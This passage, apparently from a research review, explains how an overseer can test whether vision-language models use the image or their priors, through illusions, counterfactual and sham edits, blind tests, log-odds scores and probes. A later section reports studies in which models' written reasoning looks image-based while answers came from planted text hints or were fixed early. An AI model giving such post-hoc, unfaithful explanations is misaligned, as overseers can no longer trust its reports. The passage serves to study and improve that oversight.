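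*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader set of tests, with pictures and code based on 30 findings from psychology. Three of its methods work for networks that cannot answer questions. One tests whether a trained classifier recognises altered pictures, and another compares the network's internal states for different pictures. The third trains a small decoder attached to the network, while the network's weights stay fixed. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, the decoder learns to estimate the length of a line in pictures where the fins are scattered around. The experimenters then show the network the complete figure and check whether the decoder's estimate is longer when the fins point outwards.

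Nine of the experiments were run on 15 networks. The networks resembled people in how they represented partly hidden shapes, and most decoders overestimated the lower of two equal arcs in the Jastrow illusion, as people do. But some estimates were ten times the real size. Results for the Ebbinghaus illusion were mixed, and most networks showed no Müller-Lyer effect. Each reported result came from the layer with the largest difference between conditions, which makes it easier to find an effect by chance. Some of the similarities disappeared in more detailed analyses.

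The Müller-Lyer result may help explain the earlier finding that Claude models often pick the line with spreading fins as the longer one. If the visual part of a model does not represent that line as longer, the answer may come from learned descriptions of how the figure looks. This evidence is indirect because the networks in MindSet are not the ones that process images for Claude.

Tests that use still pictures may also miss some illusions. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) reports that primate brains shift their spatial coordinates during one illusion, while vision networks do not. The article attributes the difference to processing that depends on what came before. A network that handles each image separately carries nothing over from earlier ones.

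### When a failure reflects the test

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, warned against treating every failure as evidence of a missing ability. Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. A child may understand a sentence but be unable to repeat it. Similarly, a network may encode an outline but have no suitable way to report it. Firestone argued for giving people and machines comparable limits and tasks before drawing conclusions about their abilities.

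Comparisons often don't give people and networks the same instructions. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested both on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. People correctly identified the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%, while the figures for five networks were 35% and 27%. The researchers told people which cue to use, but for the networks they only measured the probability given to each answer. They argue that this difference cannot explain the gap in shape recognition, since the networks' shape and texture figures together came to only 61%. That is a reasonable argument against texture preference as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how well the networks would do if they could also be told to use shape.

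The set of available answers can also cause failures. According to Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle*, AI systems sometimes mistook manipulated images for crossword puzzles. "Crossword puzzle" is an ImageNet label. It might sensibly describe a whole page filled with rows of small objects, but it is the wrong answer to a question about the objects.

A network's usual labels can limit its answers on a test made for people. Two studies of fragmented outlines show how researchers can allow for this. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, showed fragmented drawings of 12 kinds of object to 50 people and 1,038 networks. People's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80%, while most networks stayed just above the chance level of 8%. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), which used a similar task,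 obtained the networks' answers both by translating their ImageNet labels into the 12 categories and by training a decoder on 120 fragmented pictures of other objects. With the decoder, the usual labels no longer limited the answers. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) avoids labels altogether by testing which images are closest to each other in the network's internal representation. It uses 68,200 greyscale images of 200 objects from many viewpoints.

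More training makes the distinction harder to apply. Doshi (2025) found that standard convolutional networks do not join separate edges into longer contours as people do, but can learn to with further training. The original network's design could evidently support the skill, but the extra training may have created the skill itself. A decoder attached to a fixed network is better evidence of what the network had already learned, although, as with the probes described earlier, the network may never use what the decoder reads.

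### When a success has another cause

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had accepted networks as models of human vision because the networks scored well on benchmarks, even though the networks failed to reproduce many findings from controlled experiments.

Many of these benchmarks measure how well a network predicts people's answers or brain activity for a collection of ordinary pictures. Biscione, Bowers and colleagues explain why a good score may mislead. Shape and texture go together in ordinary pictures, so a network that recognises objects by texture can predict activity in a brain that recognises them by shape. They cite a study of Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, in which predictions for two visual areas depended largely on the pictures' backgrounds. A picture of an ordinary four-legged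 dog is a weak test for a similar reason, since a model can give the right number of legs from either prior knowledge or the picture.

Defenders of the networks replied in the same journal. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) argued that a science of vision needs models that work on any image, and a common way to compare those models. They objected that Bowers and colleagues had offered no better model and had favoured separate explanations for separate phenomena. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argued that neural networks are a language for stating many hypotheses, so the failure of one network does not refute the approach. They wanted models to account for both ordinary pictures and laboratory experiments.

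The two sides agree more about testing than about what current networks have achieved. Brain-Score has since added data from psychological experiments, including three in MindSet. Bowers and colleagues' point about confounded cues is more useful to an overseer, because it holds whether or not networks are good models of the brain. High agreement with people doesn't show which evidence a network used. Disagreement isn't always a fault either, since a network that correctly reports two Müller-Lyer lines as equal is more accurate than most people judging by eye.

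### What human experiments take for granted

In experiments on people, researchers treat variation in a person's answers as a sign of noise in perception. Ernst and Banks used this variation to predict how much weight people give to vision and touch, and Stocker and Simoncelli used it to estimate people's prior for slow motion. A network with fixed weights computes almost exactly the same probabilities each time it receives the same input, so a language model's answers vary mainly because software picks words at random from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

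If a model's log-odds of "top" over "bottom" are 2, it will answer "top" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. An experimenter who treated this variation as perceptual noise would get three different estimates of the noise from the same network and picture. A better method is to keep the temperature fixed and measure the spread of errors over many pictures that differ in irrelevant ways, such as the position or colour of a line.

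Experimenters also assume that participants come to the task without special preparation. Large models may have memorised famous illusions, and a network's training may also include the alteration used in the test. Burgert and colleagues note that shuffling pieces of a picture resembles some methods of varying training pictures, which could make a network look less dependent on shape. However, a network with fixed weights does not learn from one separate query to the next, so it can process all five versions of a photograph. Burgert and colleagues had to show each person only one version, because people remember what they have seen.

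A fitted weight or threshold usually describes an observer who uses one strategy throughout. People sometimes switch strategies, but models can switch abruptly, as when they copied the midpoint of a stated range in the ruler experiment. Rewording the question can also change how a model approaches it. Experimenters therefore need to examine individual answers and test several wordings before taking an average to describe how the model works.

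It is also unclear what counts as one observer. Asking the same network a question 1,000 times gives a precise estimate for that network, but it is not equivalent to testing 1,000 participants. Kirubeswaran and Storrs's ten versions of PredNet gave different results, although their training differed only in its random parts. A study of 200 networks may contain fewer than 200 independent cases, because many networks learn from the same photographs.

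Finally, experimenters usually assume that a response roughly reflects what the observer believes. But people can guess or try to please the experimenter, and networks' responses can be distorted in other ways. The list of allowed labels raised the average shape bias in Kim and colleagues' data from 16% to 40%, and Gemma 3's bias toward a capital letter distorted its measured log-odds for "no". Burgert and colleagues gave people a button for unclear pictures and counted a network as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When they instead took the network's most probable category as its answer, the pattern was nearly the same. This kind of check takes little work and can show whether a result depends on how experimenters interpret responses.

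### What networks make easier

Networks are in some ways easier to test than people. An experimenter can give a network an original picture and an altered one under identical conditions, with no fatigue, practice or memory of the first picture. With the temperature set to zero, or with direct access to the probabilities, the experimenter can attribute even small differences to the alteration. Watanabe's illusion study collected far more answers than any person could give. Comparisons are less reliable on commercial services when developers change a model or its hidden instructions between tests, so the exact version matters.

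If a network's weights are public, researchers can also swap its internal states between runs or remove components, as in the experiments on recoloured objects. They can rarely make comparable interventions on people, and never as exactly.

Researchers can control what a network learns. Burgert and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the training images, while Grasse and Tata varied the noise in their networks' training speech. These experiments can show where a cue preference comes from. In human studies, researchers usually have to infer this from people whose past experience differs in many ways. Training a leading model repeatedly would cost too much for most researchers, so they run such experiments on small networks, and the results may not hold for larger ones.

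## A procedure for an overseer

An overseer may have to judge a whole model before people rely on it, or a single answer that nobody can check yet. Testing a whole model is easier, because the overseer can choose pictures with known answers. The proposed procedure below combines the tests already described. Researchers have tried its steps separately, but the full sequence and its diagnoses are untested.

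### Testing a whole model

The overseer should begin by confirming that images reach the model. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, compared the lengths of prompts with and without an X-ray. For each model, the image added a fixed number of tokens, from 66 for Qwen3-VL-32B to 578 for LLaVA-Med-7B. An overseer can run the same check on any service that reports token counts. The check shows only that an image arrived. LLaVA-Med-7B received the X-rays and still answered "yes" all 2,513 times it gave an answer.

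The overseer then takes five steps:

1. Check that the model can see the feature. Use a matched control that is equally hard to see but has no usual answer, such as a bar with four or five thin pegs in place of a dog's legs. The evidence for this step is thin, since Vo and colleagues tried their rectangle test on only one small model.
2. Run the blind test. Ask the questions without the image, then with a wrong image of the right kind. The answers show what the model favours and which questions the text gives away. Many studies support this use of the test.
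3. Show counterfactual pairs, along with sham edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. Count correct, canonical and other answers separately. This is the best-tested step, with results from dozens of models.
4. Grade the evidence. Make the altered feature fainter or plainer in steps, and plot the log-odds of the two answers. Barua and colleagues validated this kind of measurement on small open models, but for conflicts between pictures and text.
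5. Reverse the cue. Remove a leg instead of adding one, so that the evidence favours "three". Watanabe's reversed illusions support this step, but only for two models and for a different kind of picture.

The control comes before the counterfactual pairs because a model that cannot count pegs will probably miscount legs too, regardless of its prior. The blind test needs to include wrong images because Ahmed and colleagues found that a model can learn to decline to answer when the image is blank and still invent answers when the image is wrong.

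Lotfinia and colleagues came closest to validating the counterfactual and reversal steps together. They asked eight systems yes/no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a lung had collapsed. They then replaced each X-ray with another patient's, which either matched the original on the finding in question or differed from it. For answers that were originally correct, they computed

premium = share that change when the finding differs − share that change when it matches

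Three multimodal systems changed 48 to 54% of these answers when the replacement X-ray showed a different finding and 22 to 26% when it showed the same one, so their answers depended partly on the finding. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% and 13.6%, which means it responded to the swap but hardly at all to the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B changed none. The test is repeatable. The researchers fixed their rule for sorting the systems before running the swaps to a different finding, and the rule sorted all eight systems the same way on X-rays from a second hospital. It is less certain that the test identifies the right evidence, because the replacement X-rays could also differ in other findings and in medical devices.

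The same study shows that an unbalanced set of questions can produce misleading scores. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no X-rays, scored 91.8% on questions where every finding was present, because it nearly always answered "yes". When the researchers replaced the X-rays with noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal systems that had used the X-rays either declined to answer questions about findings or answered "no". Their remaining accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were "no". A leg-counting test should therefore include dogs with three, four and five legs in similar numbers.

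### From results to a diagnosis

The table gives the diagnosis for each pattern of results. The blind test has no column because it checks that the canonical answer is the one the model favours.

| Matched control | Altered picture | As the feature gets plainer | With the cue reversed | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Log-odds follow it | Answer follows | Evidence-driven |
| Right | Canonical answer | Log-odds follow it | Log-odds follow | Encoded but outweighed |
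| Right | Canonical answer | No change | No change | Probably not consulted |
| Wrong until enlarged | Canonical answer | No change until enlarged | No change until enlarged | Probably not encoded |
| Wrong at every size | Canonical answer | No change | No change | Ambiguous: not encoded or not consulted |
| Right | Canonical answer | Same answer, log-odds unavailable | Same answer, log-odds unavailable | Ambiguous: outweighed or not consulted |
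| Right | Right | Answer changes | Answer does not follow | Ambiguous: reacts to the edit or prefers one number |
| Right | Other wrong answers | Irregular | Irregular | Ambiguous: miscounts or the edit disturbs it |

Even when the model passes the control, "not consulted" is only a probable diagnosis, because an extra leg among four others may be harder to encode than a peg on a bar. A probe can help if the model's weights are public. Zhang took 83 questions for which blurring the relevant region had barely affected one model's output, and trained probes on the image encoders of six models. The probes distinguished blurred from clean pictures with 72 to 79% accuracy, while blurring changed the models' most probable next word for only 2 to 11% of the questions. Zhang infers that the encoders register the blur but the language models do not use that information. The gap is smaller than it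 looks, since guessing would score 50% on the probe's task. An encoder can also register blur without encoding the detail that the question is about, so a probe for the number of legs would be more informative.

To validate the diagnoses, researchers could create the faults themselves. They could withhold the image from a working model, shrink the image until the extra leg disappears, or train the model to answer "four" for every dog. They could then check whether someone who had not been told the fault picked the right row of the table.

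### A worked case

Suppose an overseer gets the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Pegs on a bar | Right on 184 of 200 |
| "How many legs does this dog have?" without a picture | "Four" every time |
| Ordinary dogs | "Four" for 198 of 200 |
| Sham edits | "Four" for 196 of 200 |
| Five-legged dogs | "Five" for 60, "four" for 124, other for 16 |
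| Extra leg at zero, one-third, two-thirds and full contrast | Mean log-odds of "five" over "four": −4.6, −3.8, −2.9, −1.6 |
| Three-legged dogs | "Three" for 58, "four" for 130, other for 12 |

The model can count thin pegs, and redrawing a leg does not affect its answers. On five-legged dogs, 124 of its 140 errors (89%) are the canonical answer, "four". Overlooking a leg could explain some of these errors, but not the 130 answers of "four" for three-legged dogs. At full contrast, the extra leg raises the log-odds of "five" by 3.0, making the odds about 20 times as high, but the model still favors "four" on average. The usual diagnosis would be that the model encodes the leg but the prior outweighs it.

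The average could obscure differences between pictures, so the overseer plots each picture separately. The log-odds rise for 150 of the five-legged dogs and stay flat for 50. In 40 of those 50 pictures, the extra leg is partly hidden behind another leg, which suggests an encoding failure. The other ten remain unexplained. A second photograph from another angle might help with both problems, since it adds evidence and may reveal the hidden leg.

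### How many pictures to use

Suppose the overseer wants to know whether retraining has reduced the share of altered pictures that get the canonical answer from 20% to 10%. For a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.20, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 pictures per group. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385, and telling 10% from 15% takes about 680.

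The canonical-error rate is calculated only over wrong answers, so comparing rates of 10% and 20% requires about 200 errors per group. If a model is wrong on half the altered pictures, getting 200 errors takes about 400 pictures. Ten versions of the same dog also provide less information than ten different dogs. Lotfinia and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their margins of error over patients instead of questions. Testing both versions of a model on the same pictures usually reduces the number needed, because differences between pictures then affect the comparison less.

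### Scoring a single answer

When nobody knows the correct answer, the overseer can still measure how much the image moved the model. Let a be the model's answer, b the main alternative, q the question and v the image. The image-removal score is

R = log [P(a | v, q) / P(b | v, q)] − log [P(a | q) / P(b | q)]

For the ordinary dog described earlier, where the prior favoured "four" by 99 to 1 and the picture favoured it by 20 to 1, the score is the logarithm of 20, about 3.0. The probability of "four" rises only from 99% to 99.95%, so an overseer who looked at probabilities would think the picture had hardly mattered.

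Even in log-odds, the score can be near zero when the prior and the image agree. Suppose a model follows whichever source favours its answer more strongly, and both its prior and an ordinary photograph favour "four" by 99 to 1. The log-odds are 4.6 with or without the photograph, so R is zero. But if the photograph had shown a fifth leg and favoured "five" by 200 to 1, the model would have answered "five", so its answer of "four" was evidence-driven despite the score. An evidence-driven answer can also score near zero if the model, when given no image, answers as though it had been shown an ordinary dog.

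A high score can be just as misleading. From the question "How many legs does this animal have?" alone, a model might give "four" odds of only 3 to 1 over "five". If the picture shows that the animal is a dog, the model's prior about dogs could raise those odds to 99 to 1. R would then be 3.5, even though the legs in the picture contributed nothing.

Comparing the wording of two replies has similar limits. *Mirage Probes* classes a case as ambiguous when the model gives one confident answer with the image and a different one without it. The model may have used evidence from the image, or the image's presence may have prompted it to invent a different answer. An overseer has reason to investigate an answer when R is low, but no reason to trust it just because R is high.

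### Hiding or editing the decisive region

*Evidence-RL* argues that sensitivity to the whole image is not enough, because damaging all of it at once does not show whether the answer depended on the decisive part. One example is a car with one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare. Two responses gave the correct answer, "4", one by assuming that a sedan has two wheels at each end and the other by finding the unusual arrangement.

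The paper takes the drop in log-probability described earlier, here called s_region, and turns its comparison with other regions of the same size into a single score:

m = tanh [(s_region − mean of other drops) / (standard deviation of other drops + ε)]

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the decisive region gives a drop of 0.4 and the others average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, m is about 0.76. This looks high even though a drop of 0.4 reduces the answer's probability by only a third, so an overseer should look at s_region as well as m.

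The choice of region affects the score. When the researchers replaced the proposed region with a randomly chosen object, the average m fell from 0.268 to 0.015. But the proposed region beat a random one in only 63.6% of cases. That may be enough for training, which averages over many examples, but it is weak evidence about any single answer. The method also worked less well on questions about whether an object was present, where responses with the same answer seldom received different scores.

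An unchanged answer under a mask doesn't show that the answer was prior-driven, because even experts can answer correctly without the decisive region. When Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that radiologists had marked as the evidence, three multimodal systems changed 17.5 to 33.5% of their correct answers. When the researchers instead covered an equal area at an anatomically similar position, the systems changed 9.6 to 15.3%. Two radiologists who read a sample of the same masked X-rays changed 38% and 13% of their correct answers. The researchers had asked them to judge from the rest of the image, which often contained other signs of the finding. The marked regions were also imperfect, since two radiologists rated only 58 and 47 of 120 as accurate.

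Editing the relevant part of the image to support another answer is more informative, and it works even when the overseer doesn't know the correct answer. If the model says "four" when asked how many legs a dog has in a customer's photograph, the overseer can add a leg and ask again. A change to "five" shows that the legs in the image can change the answer. If the answer stays the same, the overseer can make the added leg easier to see and check whether the log-odds of "five" against "four" rise.

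Each edit needs a sham version, in which the same editor redraws the photograph without removing anything. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) made both versions of 500 photographs, removing one object from each in the real edit. When Qwen3.5-9B answered before explaining itself, removing an object changed 9.4% of its answers and redrawing changed 3.6%. When it reasoned first, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. Because redrawing alone changes some answers, a single changed answer is weak evidence that the model relied on the removed object. Comparing several edits with several sham edits of the same photograph gives much better evidence.

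### Comparing layers with and without the image

An overseer with access to a model's hidden states can see how much the image changed the computation, even if the answer stayed the same. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, ran each question with and without its image and compared the last token's hidden state at every layer. They divided the questions into those where removing the image changed the answer and those where it did not. In the early layers, the image altered the hidden states about equally in both groups. From a layer that Long and colleagues call the visual integration point onwards, it altered them more in the group whose answers had changed. This layer appeared in all 60 combinations of ten models and six datasets. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, it fell between layers 18 and 20.

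They then average the distance d between the two states from the integration point l* to the last layer L:

TVI = [1 / (L − l* + 1)] × Σₗ d(zₗ with image, zₗ without image), for l = l* to L

Total visual integration (TVI) had a rank correlation of 0.72 with correct answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a benchmark designed to expose priors, compared with 0.30 for the change in the model's output and 0.09 for attention to the image. For InternVL3-8B on another benchmark, TVI's correlation was only slightly higher than that of the change in output (0.57 versus 0.56).

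The late layers largely determine the answer, so they should differ more when the answers differ. TVI also shares the main weakness of the image-removal score, because recognising a dog could change the hidden states a great deal without any contribution from its legs. In one test, when Long and colleagues used a method that makes the model attend more to the image, TVI nearly quadrupled, from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy rose only from 50.0 to 52.3%. A more specific test would compare the hidden states for the original photograph with those for the edited one and for a sham edit. The distance between the states would still not show whether the change affected the answer. Testing that requires swapping the states.

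### What confidence shows

Zhang found almost no relationship between how confident a model sounds and whether it used the image. On questions about whether an object was present, the correlation between stated confidence and sensitivity to blurring the object ranged from −0.08 to 0.05 across six models.

Stated confidence also depends little on the model's written account of the image. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, replaced the visual description in a model's reasoning with a different one and compared its confidence ratings. The ratings hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-VL-4B, and in 82 to 90% for a version trained to give better-calibrated confidence. Hiding part of the reasoning lowered confidence slightly, but hiding all of it raised confidence again.

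The model's own expressions of doubt also had little effect on its ratings. When Qwen3-VL-4B wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence changed by no more than 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 78.5% of cases. The ratings may have reflected the image, since the model could see it throughout, but the experiments show that a rating is not a reliable summary of the reasoning before it.

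The probability a model assigns to its answer is not a reliable sign of grounding either. Lotfinia and colleagues compared correct answers that changed when they masked the X-ray's marked region with correct answers that did not. Qwen3-VL-32B assigned an average probability of 82% to the answers that changed and 94% to those that did not. The other systems that used the X-rays showed the same pattern. An ideal observer would show it too, because an answer with a narrow lead is easier to overturn, so the pattern does not mean that confident answers ignore the image.

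Researchers can train a separate network, called a probe, to give a better estimate. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained one on a model's hidden state just before the model answers. The training penalised the probe unless it was more confident with the real image than with a black one. Across five open models, the probe scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 78.6% of the time, the best average among the methods compared.

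The probe predicts whether an answer is correct, not whether it came from the image or from the model's prior. It was trained to be more confident with the image than without it for every correct answer, including those the model would have given without the image. It may therefore be very confident that an ordinary dog has "four" legs, whether or not the model used the legs in the image to answer.

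### What written reasoning shows

A reviewer who reads only the reasoning a model writes before its answer has little basis for judging whether the model used the image. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one. *Evidence-RL* makes the same argument formally. If a judge sees only the question and the answer, and two responses give the same answer from different sources, the judge's score carries no information about which source produced the answer.

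*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* tested whether models' explanations mention the evidence that affects their answers. The researchers removed an object from a photograph, then recorded how far the answer probabilities moved and whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. For reasoning written before the answer, the correlation between the two, averaged across eight models, was 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. For explanations written after the answer, it was 0.30 and 0.26. The later explanations may do better because the answer is already fixed when the model writes them.

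The study also shows that a simpler score can make a model look better than it is. This score counts a failure only if removing the object changes the answer and the explanation does not mention the object. Every model scored at least 0.86 out of 1, largely because few answers changed.

One reason for the weak link may be that models often settle on an answer early. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tracked answer probabilities through the reasoning of 18 models. The final answer was often the most probable one before the reasoning began or within its first few steps. Visual details that appear later may therefore justify a choice the model has already made. The study also added misleading text hints to mathematics problems shown entirely in an image. Models trained to reason at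 length mentioned the hints more often, but their long, fluent explanations could still seem based on the image when the answer came from the hint.

Checking each visual claim against the image can still catch errors. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, used other vision-language models to judge each descriptive step, then had the original model rewrite the steps that failed. This reduced false descriptions without lowering accuracy. But a true description does not show that the answer depended on it. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that models which include pieces of the image in their reasoning largely make little use of them. An overseer can treat the reasoning as a suggestion about which part of the image to alter, such as a shadow on the left lung that the reasoning mentions.

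### Problems in use

A model may examine a conspicuously altered picture more closely than an ordinary one. A five-legged dog may prompt it to count the legs, whereas a slightly abnormal scan may not prompt a similar check. Less striking changes, such as a clock with one missing numeral, would better reflect everyday use. The overseer should scatter altered pictures among many ordinary ones and start a new conversation for each picture. Otherwise, earlier altered pictures may lead the model to treat the next one as altered too. If the model's written reasoning mentions that a picture looks edited, the overseer should report that case separately.

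Public tests lose value once they enter training data. Asadi and colleagues suspect that this has already happened to the benchmarks they used. MedGemma, a specialised medical model, may also have seen some of Lotfinia and colleagues' test images, because it was trained on X-rays and reports from the collection that supplied most of their questions. An overseer should make new pictures, keep some of them private, and suspect that a model was trained on the published pictures if it does much better on them than on new ones of the same kind.

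The overseer often can't get the probabilities needed for the image-removal score from a closed model. The overseer can estimate them by asking the same question many times at a fixed temperature, but this works poorly for confident answers. With 100 repetitions, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.2 for an answer that appears half the time and 1.0 for one that appears 99% of the time. A rise from 99% to 99.9% changes the log-odds by 2.3 but would usually add only one matching answer in 100.

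Even when a service provides the probabilities, reasoning can make them hard to interpret. Once a model has written "the dog has four legs", it is nearly certain to repeat that answer, whatever the image contributed earlier. Rerunning the whole response, including the reasoning, gives a better estimate of the answer's probability. The overseer can instead use swaps and edits, which require only the answers. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that their full set of swaps and masks takes a few thousand extra queries per system. They tested only open models, but the same swaps would work on any system that accepts an image and a question.
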